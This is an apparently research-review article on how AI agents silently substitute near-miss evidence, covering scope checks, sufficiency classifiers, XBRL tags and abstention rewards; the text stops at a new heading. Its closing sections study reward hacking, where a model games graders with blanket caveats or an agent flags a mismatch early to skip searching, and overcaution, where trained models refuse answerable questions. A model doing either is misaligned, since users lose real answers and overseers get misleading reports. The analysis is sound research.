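Developers can add several checks around a model without changing the model, including a reminder of the original question. In the earlier experiments, two instructions to use only evidence that fits the question reduced the share of lure answers but did not eliminate them. A more specific check has the agent list the qualifiers that define the question's scope and compare each source with them one at a time.

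### Comparing a source with the question

Suppose a user asks for the free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital spending) of Harlan Tools, an invented company, in its 2025 fiscal year. The agent finds a press release that gives operating cash flow of $310 million for the fourth quarter. Before the agent answers, the check takes four steps:

1. Write the question as a list of fields, such as company, quantity and period.
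2. Fill in the same fields from the source, using its headings and footnotes as well as the sentence with the number. The model should preferably do this without seeing the question, so that it cannot fill a gap in the source by copying from the question.
3. Compare the two lists and mark each field as a match, a mismatch or unstated.
4. Answer if every field matches. Otherwise, search for whatever would resolve the difference. If that fails, give the nearest figure and flag how it differs.

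| Field | Question | Press release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Harlan Tools | Harlan Tools | Match |
| Quantity | Free cash flow | Operating cash flow | Mismatch |
| Period | Fiscal 2025 | Fourth quarter of fiscal 2025 | Mismatch |
| Currency | US dollars | US dollars | Match |
| Businesses included | The whole company | No mention of a division sold that year | Unstated |

The agent can now look for an annual cash flow statement that lists capital spending. If the annual report gives operating cash flow of $940 million and capital spending of $260 million, free cash flow was $680 million. Without the check, the agent might have reported the quarterly figure of $310 million, or multiplied it by four to get $1,240 million, almost twice the correct amount. If the agent cannot find the annual report, it can give the quarterly figure and explain that this covers three months and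 does not subtract capital spending.

Several recent systems use parts of this procedure. *Charts as Epistemic Actions for Experience-Driven Agentic Data Analysis* (2026) has a guideline for the first step, which it calls a "metric contract". The agent specifies the entity, population, numerator, denominator, time window and aggregation method before it calculates anything, then compares its conclusions with that contract. *FinSkillOps* (2026) describes a narrower check on dates. An agent had answered a question about fiscal 2025 using later changes to export controls. It answered correctly once it had a rule to prefer evidence from the period in the question and to send the case for review if later events would change the answer.

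Comparing fields can miss a mismatch. The program that checked investment memos used nearly the same fields but did not refute annual sales figures in a section about one quarter.

### When a field is unstated

A mismatch is a clear reason not to use a number as the answer, but a blank field could be either a match or a mismatch. If a check treats blanks as matches, it will let silent substitutions through, but if it treats them as mismatches, it will flag nearly every source, because few pages state all their qualifiers.

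Missing details can make a cash flow figure ambiguous. US companies' quarterly reports usually give cash flow from the start of the fiscal year. If an agent sees "cash from operations: $700 million" in a third-quarter report but not the column heading, it cannot tell whether the figure covers three months or nine.

When a database query leaves a restriction blank, it also counts the records that the restriction would have excluded. *DataSTORM* (2026), which describes a system that writes reports from databases, gives an example of two queries behind the same regional claim. One counted only events in Sudan, while the other had no restriction on country, so the blank in the second query is a mismatch.

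The question can also leave out details, and some of them don't matter. *Are We Asking the Right Questions?* (2025) separates questions that need no date, such as when the Eiffel Tower was completed, from those that make no sense without one, such as "What was the stock price of Apple?" In other undated questions, the user probably wants the latest figure. Models may not ask about the missing details that matter. *FinInteract* (2026), a benchmark of ambiguous financial questions, found that models almost never ask which recognition basis (the rule for when a company counts its revenue) the user means. They tend to ask about the period or company instead, and present the default basis as fact.

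Two fields can also have the same label but different meanings. One question in *FinRetrieval* (2026) is about the gun maker Smith & Wesson in the fourth quarter of fiscal 2015. Agents commonly looked up the fourth quarter of the calendar year, but the company's fiscal year ends in April. In another case, a full-year figure for the timeshare company Marriott Vacations was stored under "2020Q4", so a literal comparison of labels would have rejected the right number.

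An agent can deal with a blank by working out the answer under each plausible value. If the division that Harlan Tools sold had generated $5 million in cash, omitting that amount would barely change the answer, and the agent wouldn't need to mention it. If the division had generated $200 million, the agent should search again or flag the uncertainty. The difference between three months and nine months is almost always too large to ignore.

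### Sufficiency classifiers

A sufficiency classifier assesses whether the retrieved material as a whole is sufficient context for the question, rather than comparing individual fields. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient if and only if the question has some answer that is plausible given the information in that context.

The classifier therefore does not need to know the right answer. A false passage with the right scope can count as sufficient, but a near miss should not. Under the definition, one sentence in the context can also settle a detail that another leaves open. "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to tell which country he lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. If the context also says that he took a train from Paris to Marseille, it is sufficient.

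Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the classifier. They prompted it to list the questions it would need to resolve, including any hidden assumptions, then answer them and give a verdict. With one worked example in the prompt, its verdicts matched human labels on 93% of 115 cases.

Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would discard many correct answers. Leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient context, depending on the model and dataset. Some of those answers came from memory, some were lucky guesses, and others combined what the model already knew with one missing fact from the passages.

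Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence, meaning its own estimate that its answer was correct. A simple statistical model used these two signals to predict errors, and the system abstained when the predicted risk was too high. Its operator can move the threshold to answer more questions or make fewer mistakes. The combination raised the share of the system's answers that were correct by 2% to 10% compared with using confidence alone. On one dataset, MuSiQue, the sufficiency label did not help Gemma 27B.

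### The rise from 10.2% to 66.1%

The best-known figures from this work describe one model, Gemma, whose wrong answers rose from 10.2% without context to 66.1% with insufficient context. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), a Google blog post about the study, gives these figures as an example but does not name the dataset in its text.

The paper's other numbers suggest that the 66.1% figure is for MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts. Of the 500 MuSiQue questions in the study, 277 had insufficient context, and 183 wrong answers out of 277 is 66.1%. FreshQA had 102 insufficient cases, and no whole number out of 102 gives 66.1%. The figure can't be for HotpotQA, the third dataset, because Gemma answered 37.9% of its insufficient cases correctly, and 37.9% and 66.1% add up to more than 100%.

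The two percentages also probably cover different questions. In the paper's breakdown, the rate without context covers every question in a dataset, while the rate with insufficient context covers only those for which retrieval failed. Those questions may be harder, so the passages may not account for the whole increase. Of the 52 cases that people had labelled as having insufficient context, Gemma answered 34.6% incorrectly, GPT-4o 15.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 40.4%.

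Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, repeat the 10.2% and 66.1% figures without mentioning that they are for Gemma, so a reader would mistake them for a finding about language models in general.

### Newer classifiers and a product

Chen and colleagues' own experiments give broader evidence that models answer when they should not. They told 12 models, none larger than 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models answered 40.0% to 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence, and refused up to 29.7% of those with sufficient evidence.

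The RINSE method scores the evidence before the main model writes anything. It adds up three scores: how well the passages cover each part of the question, whether any passage contains text that looks like an answer, and whether the internal state of a small language model resembles its state when evidence is sufficient. In tests on pairs of one sufficient and one insufficient case, RINSE gave the sufficient case the higher score 83.7% of the time, where chance is 50%. It took about 37 milliseconds per question.

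GPT-6 Luna, using the prompt from *Sufficient Context*, scored 78.4%. Its yes-or-no answers often gave both cases the same label, which counted as half a point, so the comparison favours a method with a continuous score. RINSE did worst on SQuAD 2.0, the dataset closest to near-miss evidence, where people wrote unanswerable questions to fit a passage. It scored 68.4% there, while GPT-6 Luna scored 79.9%. Easy negatives make a poor test. On this dataset, counting the words that a question shared with the passage identified unrelated questions 99.3% of the time, but near-miss questions only 57.3% of the time.

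*SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) checks a proposed answer as well as the evidence. Its verdict is supported, refuted or insufficient, and only a supported answer goes to the user. The system scores each passage separately, then a second classifier combines the scores, because an answer may depend on facts from several passages. On questions built from HotpotQA, it reached a macro-F1 of 0.908, compared with 0.728 for GPT-4o. A simpler model given all the passages at once reached 0.889, so most of the advantage over scoring passages separately may come from considering them together.

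Even on this test, when the system answered only 30% of the questions, 16.4% of its answers lacked adequate support, down from 25.9%. The ranking reversed on HaluBench, a separate set of supported and unsupported answers, where SURE-RAG's F1 for detecting unsafe answers was 0.334 and GPT-4o's was 0.739. Good results on evidence that researchers have altered may therefore not carry over to other errors.

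*Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google component, the Sufficient Context Agent, that identifies what is missing instead of only labelling the evidence "insufficient". It reads the question, the retrieved text and a draft answer. In one example, a doctor asks about a patient's medication, diet and allergic reactions, and the first search finds only the medication and diet. The component reports that information on allergic reactions is missing and suggests searching for "rashes" or "adverse events".

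The product was in public preview in June 2026. Google reports that it answered 90.1% of 824 multi-step questions correctly when it also had to choose among four document collections. Google compared it with a system that searches only once, so the result does not show how much the sufficiency check contributed. A missing allergy record is also easier to notice than one that nearly matches the question.

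### Checks on finished text

Another approach is to check the text after the agent has written it. *Scientist Crew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) describes a system of 30 agents that turns research results into a paper. One agent compares each citation with the abstract of the cited work. Another compares the paper's claims with a ledger of what the data support.

To test these auditors, Nguyen and Bagci planted 11 errors in one finished paper by pointing five citations at the wrong works and widening six claims beyond what the evidence supported. The auditors caught all 11 errors in each of three repetitions. They raised two false alarms on the untouched claims and none on the untouched citations.

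The 11 errors are a very small sample, and the repetitions reused them. Even if they were a random sample of real errors, a perfect score would be consistent with a miss rate of up to about 24% (the 95% upper limit). They were also probably easier to find than real errors. One claim described a comparison nobody had run, and another reported a mechanism nobody had measured. An auditor could check either against the study's records.

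The errors people found in finished papers were subtler. One paper the system wrote began with "Label noise lowers the accuracy of linear classifiers", but the study had tested only logistic regression. The auditor had linked a similar sentence to the correct claim in the ledger and accepted the broader wording. Across five papers, people identified five sentences that claimed too much, and the auditor caught three of them.

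Nguyen and Bagci then had the auditor start by listing what the study had not tested. It caught four of the five and wrongly flagged 21 of 173 acceptable sentences, down from 24. They wrote the new rules after seeing the errors, so this is not an independent test. Still, listing the limits makes the difference in scope explicit, much as the field-by-field check does. A simple program that searched for the listed terms caught two of the five.

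### Machine-readable definitions

All these checks are easier if the source labels its fields. US companies must tag the numbers in their financial statements in a format called XBRL. *Reclassified to Conform* (Martin, 2026) shows one such record from Apple's 2021 annual report. The record tags the printed "880" as proceeds from issuing common stock and gives Apple's identification number, the dates September 29, 2019 to September 26, 2020, the unit (US dollars), and the rounding. A program can compare these fields without interpreting any prose.

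A 2026 news report by Lugo, *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds*, describes evidence that this helps. The evidence comes from *Can AI be trusted with financial data?* by Marcelo Farr, William Johnson, Ariel Markelevich and Alexis Montecinos, who took 5,000 annual reports from 2014 to 2023 and had a language model find 26 accounting figures. Markelevich (2025) had already published some of the results, including the rate of scale errors, such as reading millions as thousands. The last column below subtracts scale errors from the total.

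| Format | All errors | Scale errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 18.24% | 8.16% | 10.08% |
| HTML | 15.75% | 5.81% | 9.94% |
| XBRL | 9.19% | 0.11% | 9.08% |

If both accounts use the same results, nearly all of the improvement came from fixing the scale. Other errors, such as picking the wrong line, fell by only about one percentage point. The benefit was larger for figures in the notes to the financial statements, where the total error rate was 29.19% with plain text and 7.37% with XBRL.

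Tags also cannot settle what a question means. *When AI Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (Fastabend, 2026) describes an experiment with tagged filings from 100 large US companies. Fastabend, who runs the XBRL unit at Germany's financial regulator, asked a model five times which companies had higher revenue but lower net income in 2024. He got five different answers, all based on real values, because the official list of tags has 80 concepts related to revenue. When he added code to choose one of these concepts, the answers became consistent, but he could not confirm that they were correct. Free cash flow is similarly ambiguous because US accounting rules do not define it and it has no standard tag.

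The same tag or label may refer to different things in reports from different years. In its 2021 report, Apple listed −$126 million under "Other" financing activities for fiscal 2020. In its 2022 report, it listed $754 million for the same line and year, because it had moved the $880 million from issuing stock into that line. Both figures are correct, and the company, label, period and currency all match, so a field-by-field check would need to record which report each number came from.

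Coverage is also limited. *Recognition Is Not Grounding* (2026) points out that European rules require tags on individual numbers mainly in the primary financial statements, while the notes are tagged only in whole blocks. Companies can also add their own tags, and most web pages have none.

### Costs and correlated errors

Each check takes time and money, and may make a good answer worse. Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When Self-Verification Hurts*, using the same model to draft and then check answers to three sets of financial questions. In one case, the draft swapped the values of two accounting measures, and the model approved it because both numbers appeared in the filing.

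On average, a general instruction to check and revise fixed 8.1% (*f*) of the required facts that the draft had missed or got wrong, but damaged 6.7% (*d*) of those it had right. If *m* is the share of required facts that are missing or wrong, the expected gain is *mf* − (1 − *m*)*d*, so the check helps only if *m* exceeds *d*/(*f* + *d*), which is about 45% with these averages. The check would therefore harm a typical draft that was mostly right.

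Guo and colleagues did better with a method that first estimates whether a draft needs repair, then prompts the model to check a specific relation and limits what it may change. It restored 14.6% of the missing or incorrect facts and damaged 2.1% of the correct ones. It used about 5,300 extra tokens per question, compared with 3,400 for the general check. The increase was much larger for the multi-agent paper-writing system, which used about 90 times as many output tokens as a single agent on the same two tasks, though its tokens covered planning and writing as well as checking. Both averaged 1.5 errors per paper.

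Repeating a check may add little if the same model makes the same mistake each time. Guo and colleagues took a majority vote of three reviews by one model, which restored 9.8% and damaged 5.5%, only slightly better than a single review. If a model misreads 10% of sources, an independent checker that misses a fifth of those errors would miss errors on 2% of all sources, while one that misreads the same sources in the same way would miss errors on close to 10%.

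*BudgetVerify* (2026) includes a check that uses more compute: it hides the draft, solves the problem again and compares the answers. This stops the draft from influencing the second attempt, but both attempts use the same context. If that context contains only evidence that nearly matches the question, both attempts may well give the same wrong answer. Comparing dates or units with a simple program avoids some of this risk if the model extracted them correctly.

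An extraction error can also make a check reject good evidence. *VeriFin* (2026) describes a system that rejected a correct answer for fiscal 2025 because it compared the answer with facts from fiscal 2026. In other cases, the source contained the necessary values, but the system abstained because it could not connect them to the terms in the question.

RINSE shows the same trade-off on a larger scale. When used as a gate that decided whether a model could answer, it cut the rate of answering from 63.6% to 51.1% when evidence was insufficient, but also from 86.1% to 78.3% when evidence was sufficient. False alarms would do less harm if the check added a flag instead of blocking the answer. An unnecessary note about the division that Harlan Tools sold takes up one line, whereas a gate that withheld the $680 million figure would leave the user without an answer.

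## Training models to flag a mismatch

Developers have to add external checks to each system and run them on every question. Training could instead make flagging a mismatch part of how the model normally answers, but only if it rewards flagging more than guessing.

### When guessing pays

Suppose training gives a model 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. If the model has a 5% chance of being right, a guess earns 0.05 points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing never scores lower than abstaining.

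Suppose the scoring now subtracts λ points for each wrong answer. If *p* is the chance of being right, answering earns *p* − λ(1 − *p*) points on average, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50% when λ = 1 and 80% when λ = 4. A model with a 60% chance of being right would average 0.2 points by answering when λ = 1 and −1 when λ = 4.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained models with this reward and called the method Reinforced Hesitation. They had first tried only describing the penalty in a prompt to 11 leading models. Even with penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer, the models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. Mohamadi and colleagues' conclusion that a prompt cannot override what training has rewarded is too strong for questions with missing information, because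 Gu and colleagues raised abstention a great deal with a prompt telling models to check for missing facts. Checking for a missing fact may be easier than weighing confidence against a penalty.

Training with the penalty reduced wrong answers. On hard maths problems, a model trained with no penalty got 11.4% wrong and almost never abstained. With λ = 1, wrong answers fell to 6.25%, while correct answers fell by only about one point, to 87.6%. With λ = 10, wrong answers fell to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34.4% of the problems. On logic puzzles, a smaller model trained with λ = 20 ended up abstaining on every puzzle.

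An abstention can also show where more effort would help. When Mohamadi and colleagues asked the λ = 1 puzzle model again each time it abstained, its accuracy rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. A search agent could likewise search again when it abstains.

Mohamadi and colleagues tested models' recall and reasoning but not their use of evidence. A model that rarely guesses when it cannot recall a fact may still copy the wrong year's figure from a page, because it does not classify that as guessing.

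Penalizing errors will reduce silent substitution only if the training data includes near misses. A model learns from its training data which kinds of answer tend to be wrong. If every page about the right state in that data also had the right year, the model would not learn to rely less on a page when the year differed.

### Rewards for abstaining

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used λ = 1, so a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. For comparison, they also trained a version that scored 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. Both versions were trained with GRPO, which samples several responses to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose a group consists of one wrong answer and one abstention. Under the comparison reward, both score −1, so training favors neither. Under TruthRL's reward, the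 abstention scores above average, so training makes it more likely.

The table gives averages over four sets of questions for Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved documents.

| Version | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Two-way reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

TruthRL cut wrong answers by far more than it cut correct ones. The drop in correct answers was larger on MuSiQue, where each question requires several facts. The model trained with TruthRL answered 15.0% of those questions correctly, compared with 26.1% for the model trained with the two-way reward. TruthRL's reward also depends only on the final answer, so a model that remembers the right figure but cites a page about another year would receive the full reward.

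In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that this reward sets the threshold at 50% for every question, however hard. Their method estimates difficulty from the sampled group. It adds 1 − 2*p̂* to the training signal for each abstention, where *p̂* is the share of attempted answers that are correct. With one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, *p̂* is 1/6 and each abstention gets a bonus of about 0.67. With five correct and one wrong, each abstention is penalized by the same amount.

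The bonus is added after GRPO has compared each response's reward with the group's average. Including the bonus in the reward itself would raise that average on hard questions, which would weaken the signal from the few correct answers. When this was tried, accuracy fell by 0.76 points.

TIAR's gains over TruthRL were small. It had a better abstention score on 17 of 31 datasets, and chance alone would produce a result at least that good about a third of the time. Pan and colleagues trained each version only once, and they leave retrieved evidence to future work.

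### Rewards that depend on the evidence

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, reward the model in stages, and a failure at one stage stops it from earning more:

1. It earns 0.5 for using the required format.
2. It earns 1 more for correctly judging whether the retrieved passages are sufficient.
3. If they are sufficient, it earns further credit for quoting the right evidence and giving the right answer.

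When the passages are insufficient, the model must state this and may then answer from memory. That answer earns no reward, and in the tests a correct guess without the disclaimer counts as an error. This is close to rewarding the model for flagging a mismatch, although the model need not specify what is missing or different.

To create the insufficient cases, the researchers replaced the gold passages in real search results with other retrieved passages. Random passages would often have been off topic, which would have made them too easy to reject. The table gives results on HotpotQA, including those for two rival training methods, TrustAlign and ARENA.

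| Model | Correct when evidence was sufficient | Disclosed or declined when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, prompt only | 89.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, GRACE | 91.6% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3 4B, TrustAlign | 11.5% | 96.6% |
| Qwen3 4B, ARENA | 90.5% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt only | 27.4% | 89.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRACE | 88.9% | 44.6% |

TrustAlign made Qwen refuse almost everything, while ARENA, whose reward doesn't account for missing evidence, made it answer even when the evidence was insufficient. GRACE did best overall with Qwen. Llama was overcautious before GRACE training, but afterwards it answered more than half of the questions it should have flagged. On QASPER, a set of questions about scientific papers, GRACE raised Qwen's rate of recognising insufficient evidence from 42.2% to 74.9%, but lowered its score on answerable questions by about five points.

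A reward can also depend on whether the model names what is missing. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on questions such as one that asks for *x*² + *y* without defining *y*. On an unanswerable question, the model earns 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 if a second model judges that it correctly identified the problem. On an answerable question, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention −1. Before this stage, they trained the model on about 4,600 worked examples, many of which showed how to abstain and explain why.

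| Version | Correct on answerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Also named the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| No reward for naming the problem | 55.9% | 17.2% | 64.5% | 50.2% |
| No worked examples | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| No penalty for needless abstention | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |

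The model learned to name the problem mainly from the worked examples. Without them, it abstained almost as often but rarely named it. The special reward added only about five points. A model ten times the size, Qwen2.5 32B, named the problem in 60.1% of cases with just five examples in its prompt, so large models may need demonstrations more than a new reward. Without the penalty for needless abstention, the model refused more than a third of the questions it could have answered (last row).

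These questions lack a fact or contain a contradiction. With a near miss, the model has a plausible figure and would have to explain why that figure is the wrong one.

### Questions about time

The training study *When Silence Is Golden* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to covering near misses, because its passages often describe the right person at the wrong time. It uses TimeQA, a set of more than 20,000 questions about facts that change over time. One question asks who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967. GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre, who was her husband at another time. It should have replied that there was no answer.

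Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B first on worked examples and then with rewards. It received 1 point for correctly replying "No Answer", up to 2 for a correct answer, and 0 for answering an unanswerable question or abstaining on an answerable one. The small model gave exactly the right answer more often than GPT-4o, by 3.5 percentage points on the easier questions and 5.8 on the harder ones. Its abstentions improved only on the easier questions, and on the harder ones it learned to avoid abstaining.

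The share of unanswerable questions in the training data strongly affected how often the model abstained. It rarely abstained when 12.4% of the questions were unanswerable, but abstained on everything when Zhou and colleagues raised the share to 50%.

The reward helps to explain both results. If 12.4% of questions are unanswerable, a model that cannot tell the two kinds of question apart, but answers about as accurately as this one did after training, would average about 0.89 points by always answering and 0.12 by always abstaining. If 50% are unanswerable, it would average about 0.51 and 0.50. Abstaining is also easier to learn, so the model could start always abstaining early in training and never learn that answering gets a slightly higher average reward.

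Whatever the model learned about time did not carry over to other questions. Before training, it correctly abstained on 1,266 of 1,531 unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0, although it also abstained on 1,047 answerable ones. After training on the easier time questions, it correctly abstained on 11 of the unanswerable questions. A model trained to notice the wrong year might fail to notice the wrong township or the wrong definition of a market share.

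### Models that abstain too much

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions, varying only the reward for abstaining. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one earned −1. If abstaining earns *r*, answering has a higher expected reward only when *p*, the probability of answering correctly, is greater than (1 + *r*)/2.

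| Reward for abstaining | Chance of being right at which answering pays | Granite 2B abstained | Qwen3 4B abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Before training, and without the option to abstain, Granite answered 46.8% of the questions correctly and Qwen 67.5%. Granite's abstentions jumped when the threshold passed its average accuracy, as one would expect if it was poor at distinguishing questions it would get right from those it would get wrong. Qwen's average was above the highest threshold, and it kept answering most questions. The percentages are rough because the test set had only about 100 questions, but the same reward can clearly work well for one model and very badly for another.

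Adding hard but answerable examples can reduce this problem. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, Park, Cho and Lee (2026) split a search agent into a searcher, which gathers evidence, and a generator, which answers or abstains. The generator earns a point for answering correctly when the evidence is sufficient or abstaining when it is not. The searcher earns a point only if the evidence is sufficient and the generator uses it to answer.

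The generator can learn to abstain habitually because abstaining is an easier way to score than answering, which requires it to accept the evidence and then work out the answer. Park and colleagues therefore mixed irrelevant or loosely related documents into sufficient evidence. The correct response was still to answer, so the generator had to learn not to abstain just because the results were messy.

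Without these training examples, the generator more often abstained on questions it should have answered. Its average accuracy on seven sets of questions also fell, from 47.2% to 44.6%. The tests did not allow abstention, so accuracy presumably fell because the generator was trained less on answering from difficult evidence.

Park and colleagues mostly decided whether evidence was sufficient by checking whether the documents contained the correct answer's text. Near misses could pass this check. If the correct answer to a question about Nebraska's minimum wage were $4.25, a page giving that figure for another state would count as sufficient evidence.

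### Judging whether evidence supports a claim

In most of these studies, a program could check the answer against a known correct answer, but whether evidence supports a claim is often a matter of judgement. In *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, Yin (2026) trained Qwen2.5 14B to refuse causal claims that rested on a flawed analysis, such as one that ignored a common cause or included only survivors. In the main test, Yin prompted the model to act on the analysis and did not ask it whether the analysis was sound.

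Yin compared the trained model with the original, a general reasoning model, and a version trained on the same material but with the answers shuffled among the claims.

| Model | Correctly refused flawed claims | Refused sound claims |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25% | 8.9% |
| General reasoning model | 10% | 28.5% |
| Trained on correct pairs | 100% | 1.1% |
| Trained on scrambled pairs | 5% | 91.1% |

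The scrambled version mainly learned to reject sound claims, which shows that practice at refusing is not enough. The model trained on correct pairs also identified the flaw in each case, which a useful flag should include.

The study gives good reasons not to expect 100% elsewhere. Each model received only 40 flawed claims, and only five of the 281 sound claims were new to the trained model. AI models did all the rating, and Yin did not record which models. The automatic judge that supplied the training reward was unreliable on this material. It marked 56.2% of the scrambled version's refusals correct, while the other raters accepted 5%. A version trained only on worked examples also reached 100%, so the study cannot show that reinforcement learning added anything.

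Yin also looked for signs that the trained model was checking numbers or calculations and found almost none. The model may have learned to recognise a few familiar kinds of flaw. A model has to compare two details to notice that a page covers nine months instead of three, and this study gives little reason to think the training would teach that.

### Training data for mismatches

Two searches of recent preprints found no study that trained a model directly on evidence that nearly matches the question and rewarded it for explaining the mismatch, but two searches are too few to rule one out. The closest work includes the time questions above and SQuAD 2.0, which has thousands of unanswerable training questions that resemble answerable ones. Both teach a model to abstain but not to explain the mismatch.

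Training data could start with pairs of examples that differ in a single qualifier. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies models' internal activity, points out that answerable and unanswerable questions taken from separate collections also differ in topic and style, and that a researcher may mistake those differences for a sign of abstention. A model in training could make the same mistake. The study avoids the problem by building both questions from one template and changing only the part that calls for abstention. Wang and colleagues built the passages in MISLEADQA in much the same way.

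It also helps to show the model one question with several versions of the evidence. *EviScope* (2026) uses four: sufficient evidence, the same evidence among unrelated passages, only unrelated passages, and evidence that conflicts. The model should answer in the first two cases, abstain in the third and report the conflict in the fourth. One system correctly dated an earthquake to 2008, but when the researchers removed the supporting passage, it reported a conflict even though nothing was left to conflict. A test that used only one version of the evidence could have missed this error.

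A set for near misses might look like this, for the question of what Nebraska's basic minimum wage was on January 1, 1997:

| Evidence | Response to reward |
|---|---|
| "On January 1, 1997, Nebraska's rate was $4.25" | $4.25, with no flag |
| "As 1997 began, Nebraska's hourly minimum stood at $4.25" | $4.25, with no flag |
| "On January 1, 1998, Nebraska's rate was $5.15" | The page gives $5.15 for 1998, not the 1997 rate |
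| Both the 1997 and the 1998 passages | $4.25, with no flag |
| A page about Nebraska's state parks | The page does not give the rate |

The second row is a harmless rewording. Without such examples, a model could score well by flagging any passage whose words differ from the question's. Some examples should also include real differences that don't matter, such as the exact day of a census. Like the documents Park and colleagues added, the fourth row teaches the model not to reject good evidence just because a near miss is also present. Real training data should use invented figures so that the model cannot answer from memory.

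Templates like these would soon become repetitive. Neighbouring questions written by a language model, as in the lazy-grounding experiments, would add variety, but people would have to check them, because a wrong label would reward a false flag. The reasoning gaps that fact-checkers identified in MISSCI could serve as explanations of subtler mismatches, such as applying results from cells to patients. All of MISSCI's claims are false, so a training set would also need sound claims based on similar studies.

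### An illustrative reward

The next table gives separate scores to silent substitution, bare abstention, a correct flag and over-flagging, which none of the rewards above does. The scores are illustrative and untested, and they apply to cases where the agent could not have found better evidence.

| Response | Evidence fits the question | Evidence is a near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the figure with no flag | 1 | −2 (silent substitution) |
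| Gives the figure and names the real difference | Not possible | 1 (correct flag) |
| Gives the figure and names a false or trivial difference | 0 (over-flagging) | −1 |
| Gives the figure with a general caveat | 0.5 | −2 |
| Abstains without explanation | −0.5 | 0.2 |

Suppose the model spots a possible difference and estimates a probability *q* that the evidence is a near miss. Flagging the difference earns *q* on average, because it scores 1 if the evidence is a near miss and 0 if it is not. Giving the figure with no flag earns (1 − *q*) − 2*q*, or 1 − 3*q*. Flagging is therefore better when *q* is above 25%. Changing the penalty from −2 to −4 lowers the threshold to about 17%, which might suit medical questions but leads to more needless warnings.

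When the evidence is close to what the question asks for but doesn't match it, a model that abstains without explanation earns a small reward because it doesn't mislead anyone. It earns much less than a model that correctly flags the mismatch, because the reader learns nothing from the abstention. This difference in reward serves the same purpose as the two-part reward in Abstain-R1.

### Blanket caveats

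A model could try to collect the reward for flagging by ending every answer with a caveat such as "definitions and dates may vary between sources". If a careless grader accepted that as a correct flag, the caveat would earn 1 on near misses and 0.5 on good evidence. If more than one in seven training questions had near-miss evidence, a model that could not tell the two apart would earn more reward on average by always adding the caveat than by never flagging.

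In the table, an answer with a general caveat never scores higher than the same answer without it, so the scoring doesn't reward adding one. But this works only if the grader can tell a general caveat from a real flag. A reliable test is to require the flag to state both values, as in "the page gives the rate for 1998, and you asked about 1997". For pairs that differ in one known qualifier, a program could check this without another model's judgment. The program should also deduct points for each false difference, or a model could get credit by listing many qualifiers, one of which happens to be right.

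A model trained to be more cautious may still be vague about what evidence is missing. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (2026) describes a model trained to investigate case files and to leave a case open when the evidence does not establish a cause. Training reduced the share of answers that overstated the evidence from 97% to 35%. But when the trained model left a case open, it named the specific missing evidence only 32% of the time. It named the right cause in 56% of cases, barely more than the 54% before training.

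Scoring examples in pairs makes indiscriminate caution easier to detect. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) tests whether models know when they can conclude that something is false because it is absent from the evidence. In each pair, one example has complete evidence and the other has evidence with the wrong scope, so only the first justifies a firm "no". In one set of results, a prompt that encouraged abstention reduced the share of pairs in which the model answered both examples with a firm "no", from 9.6% to 3.4%. But it raised the share in which the model called both unknown from 14.5% to 36.9%, and the model told fewer pairs apart overall. Training could also score examples in pairs, giving full credit only when the model answers plainly from the passage that matches the question and flags the mismatch in the passage that nearly matches.

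A search agent can also game the reward by flagging a mismatch too early. If a correct flag earns as much as a correct answer, the agent can stop at the first source that nearly matches, describe the difference accurately and receive full reward without looking for the figure the user wanted. A flag should therefore earn less when the agent could have found a matching source. Developers can control this during training by including the gold page in the agent's search index for some questions and leaving it out for others. Park and colleagues' separate reward for the searcher would also help, since the searcher earns nothing until it finds sufficient evidence.

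## How to test whether a model flags or silently substitutes

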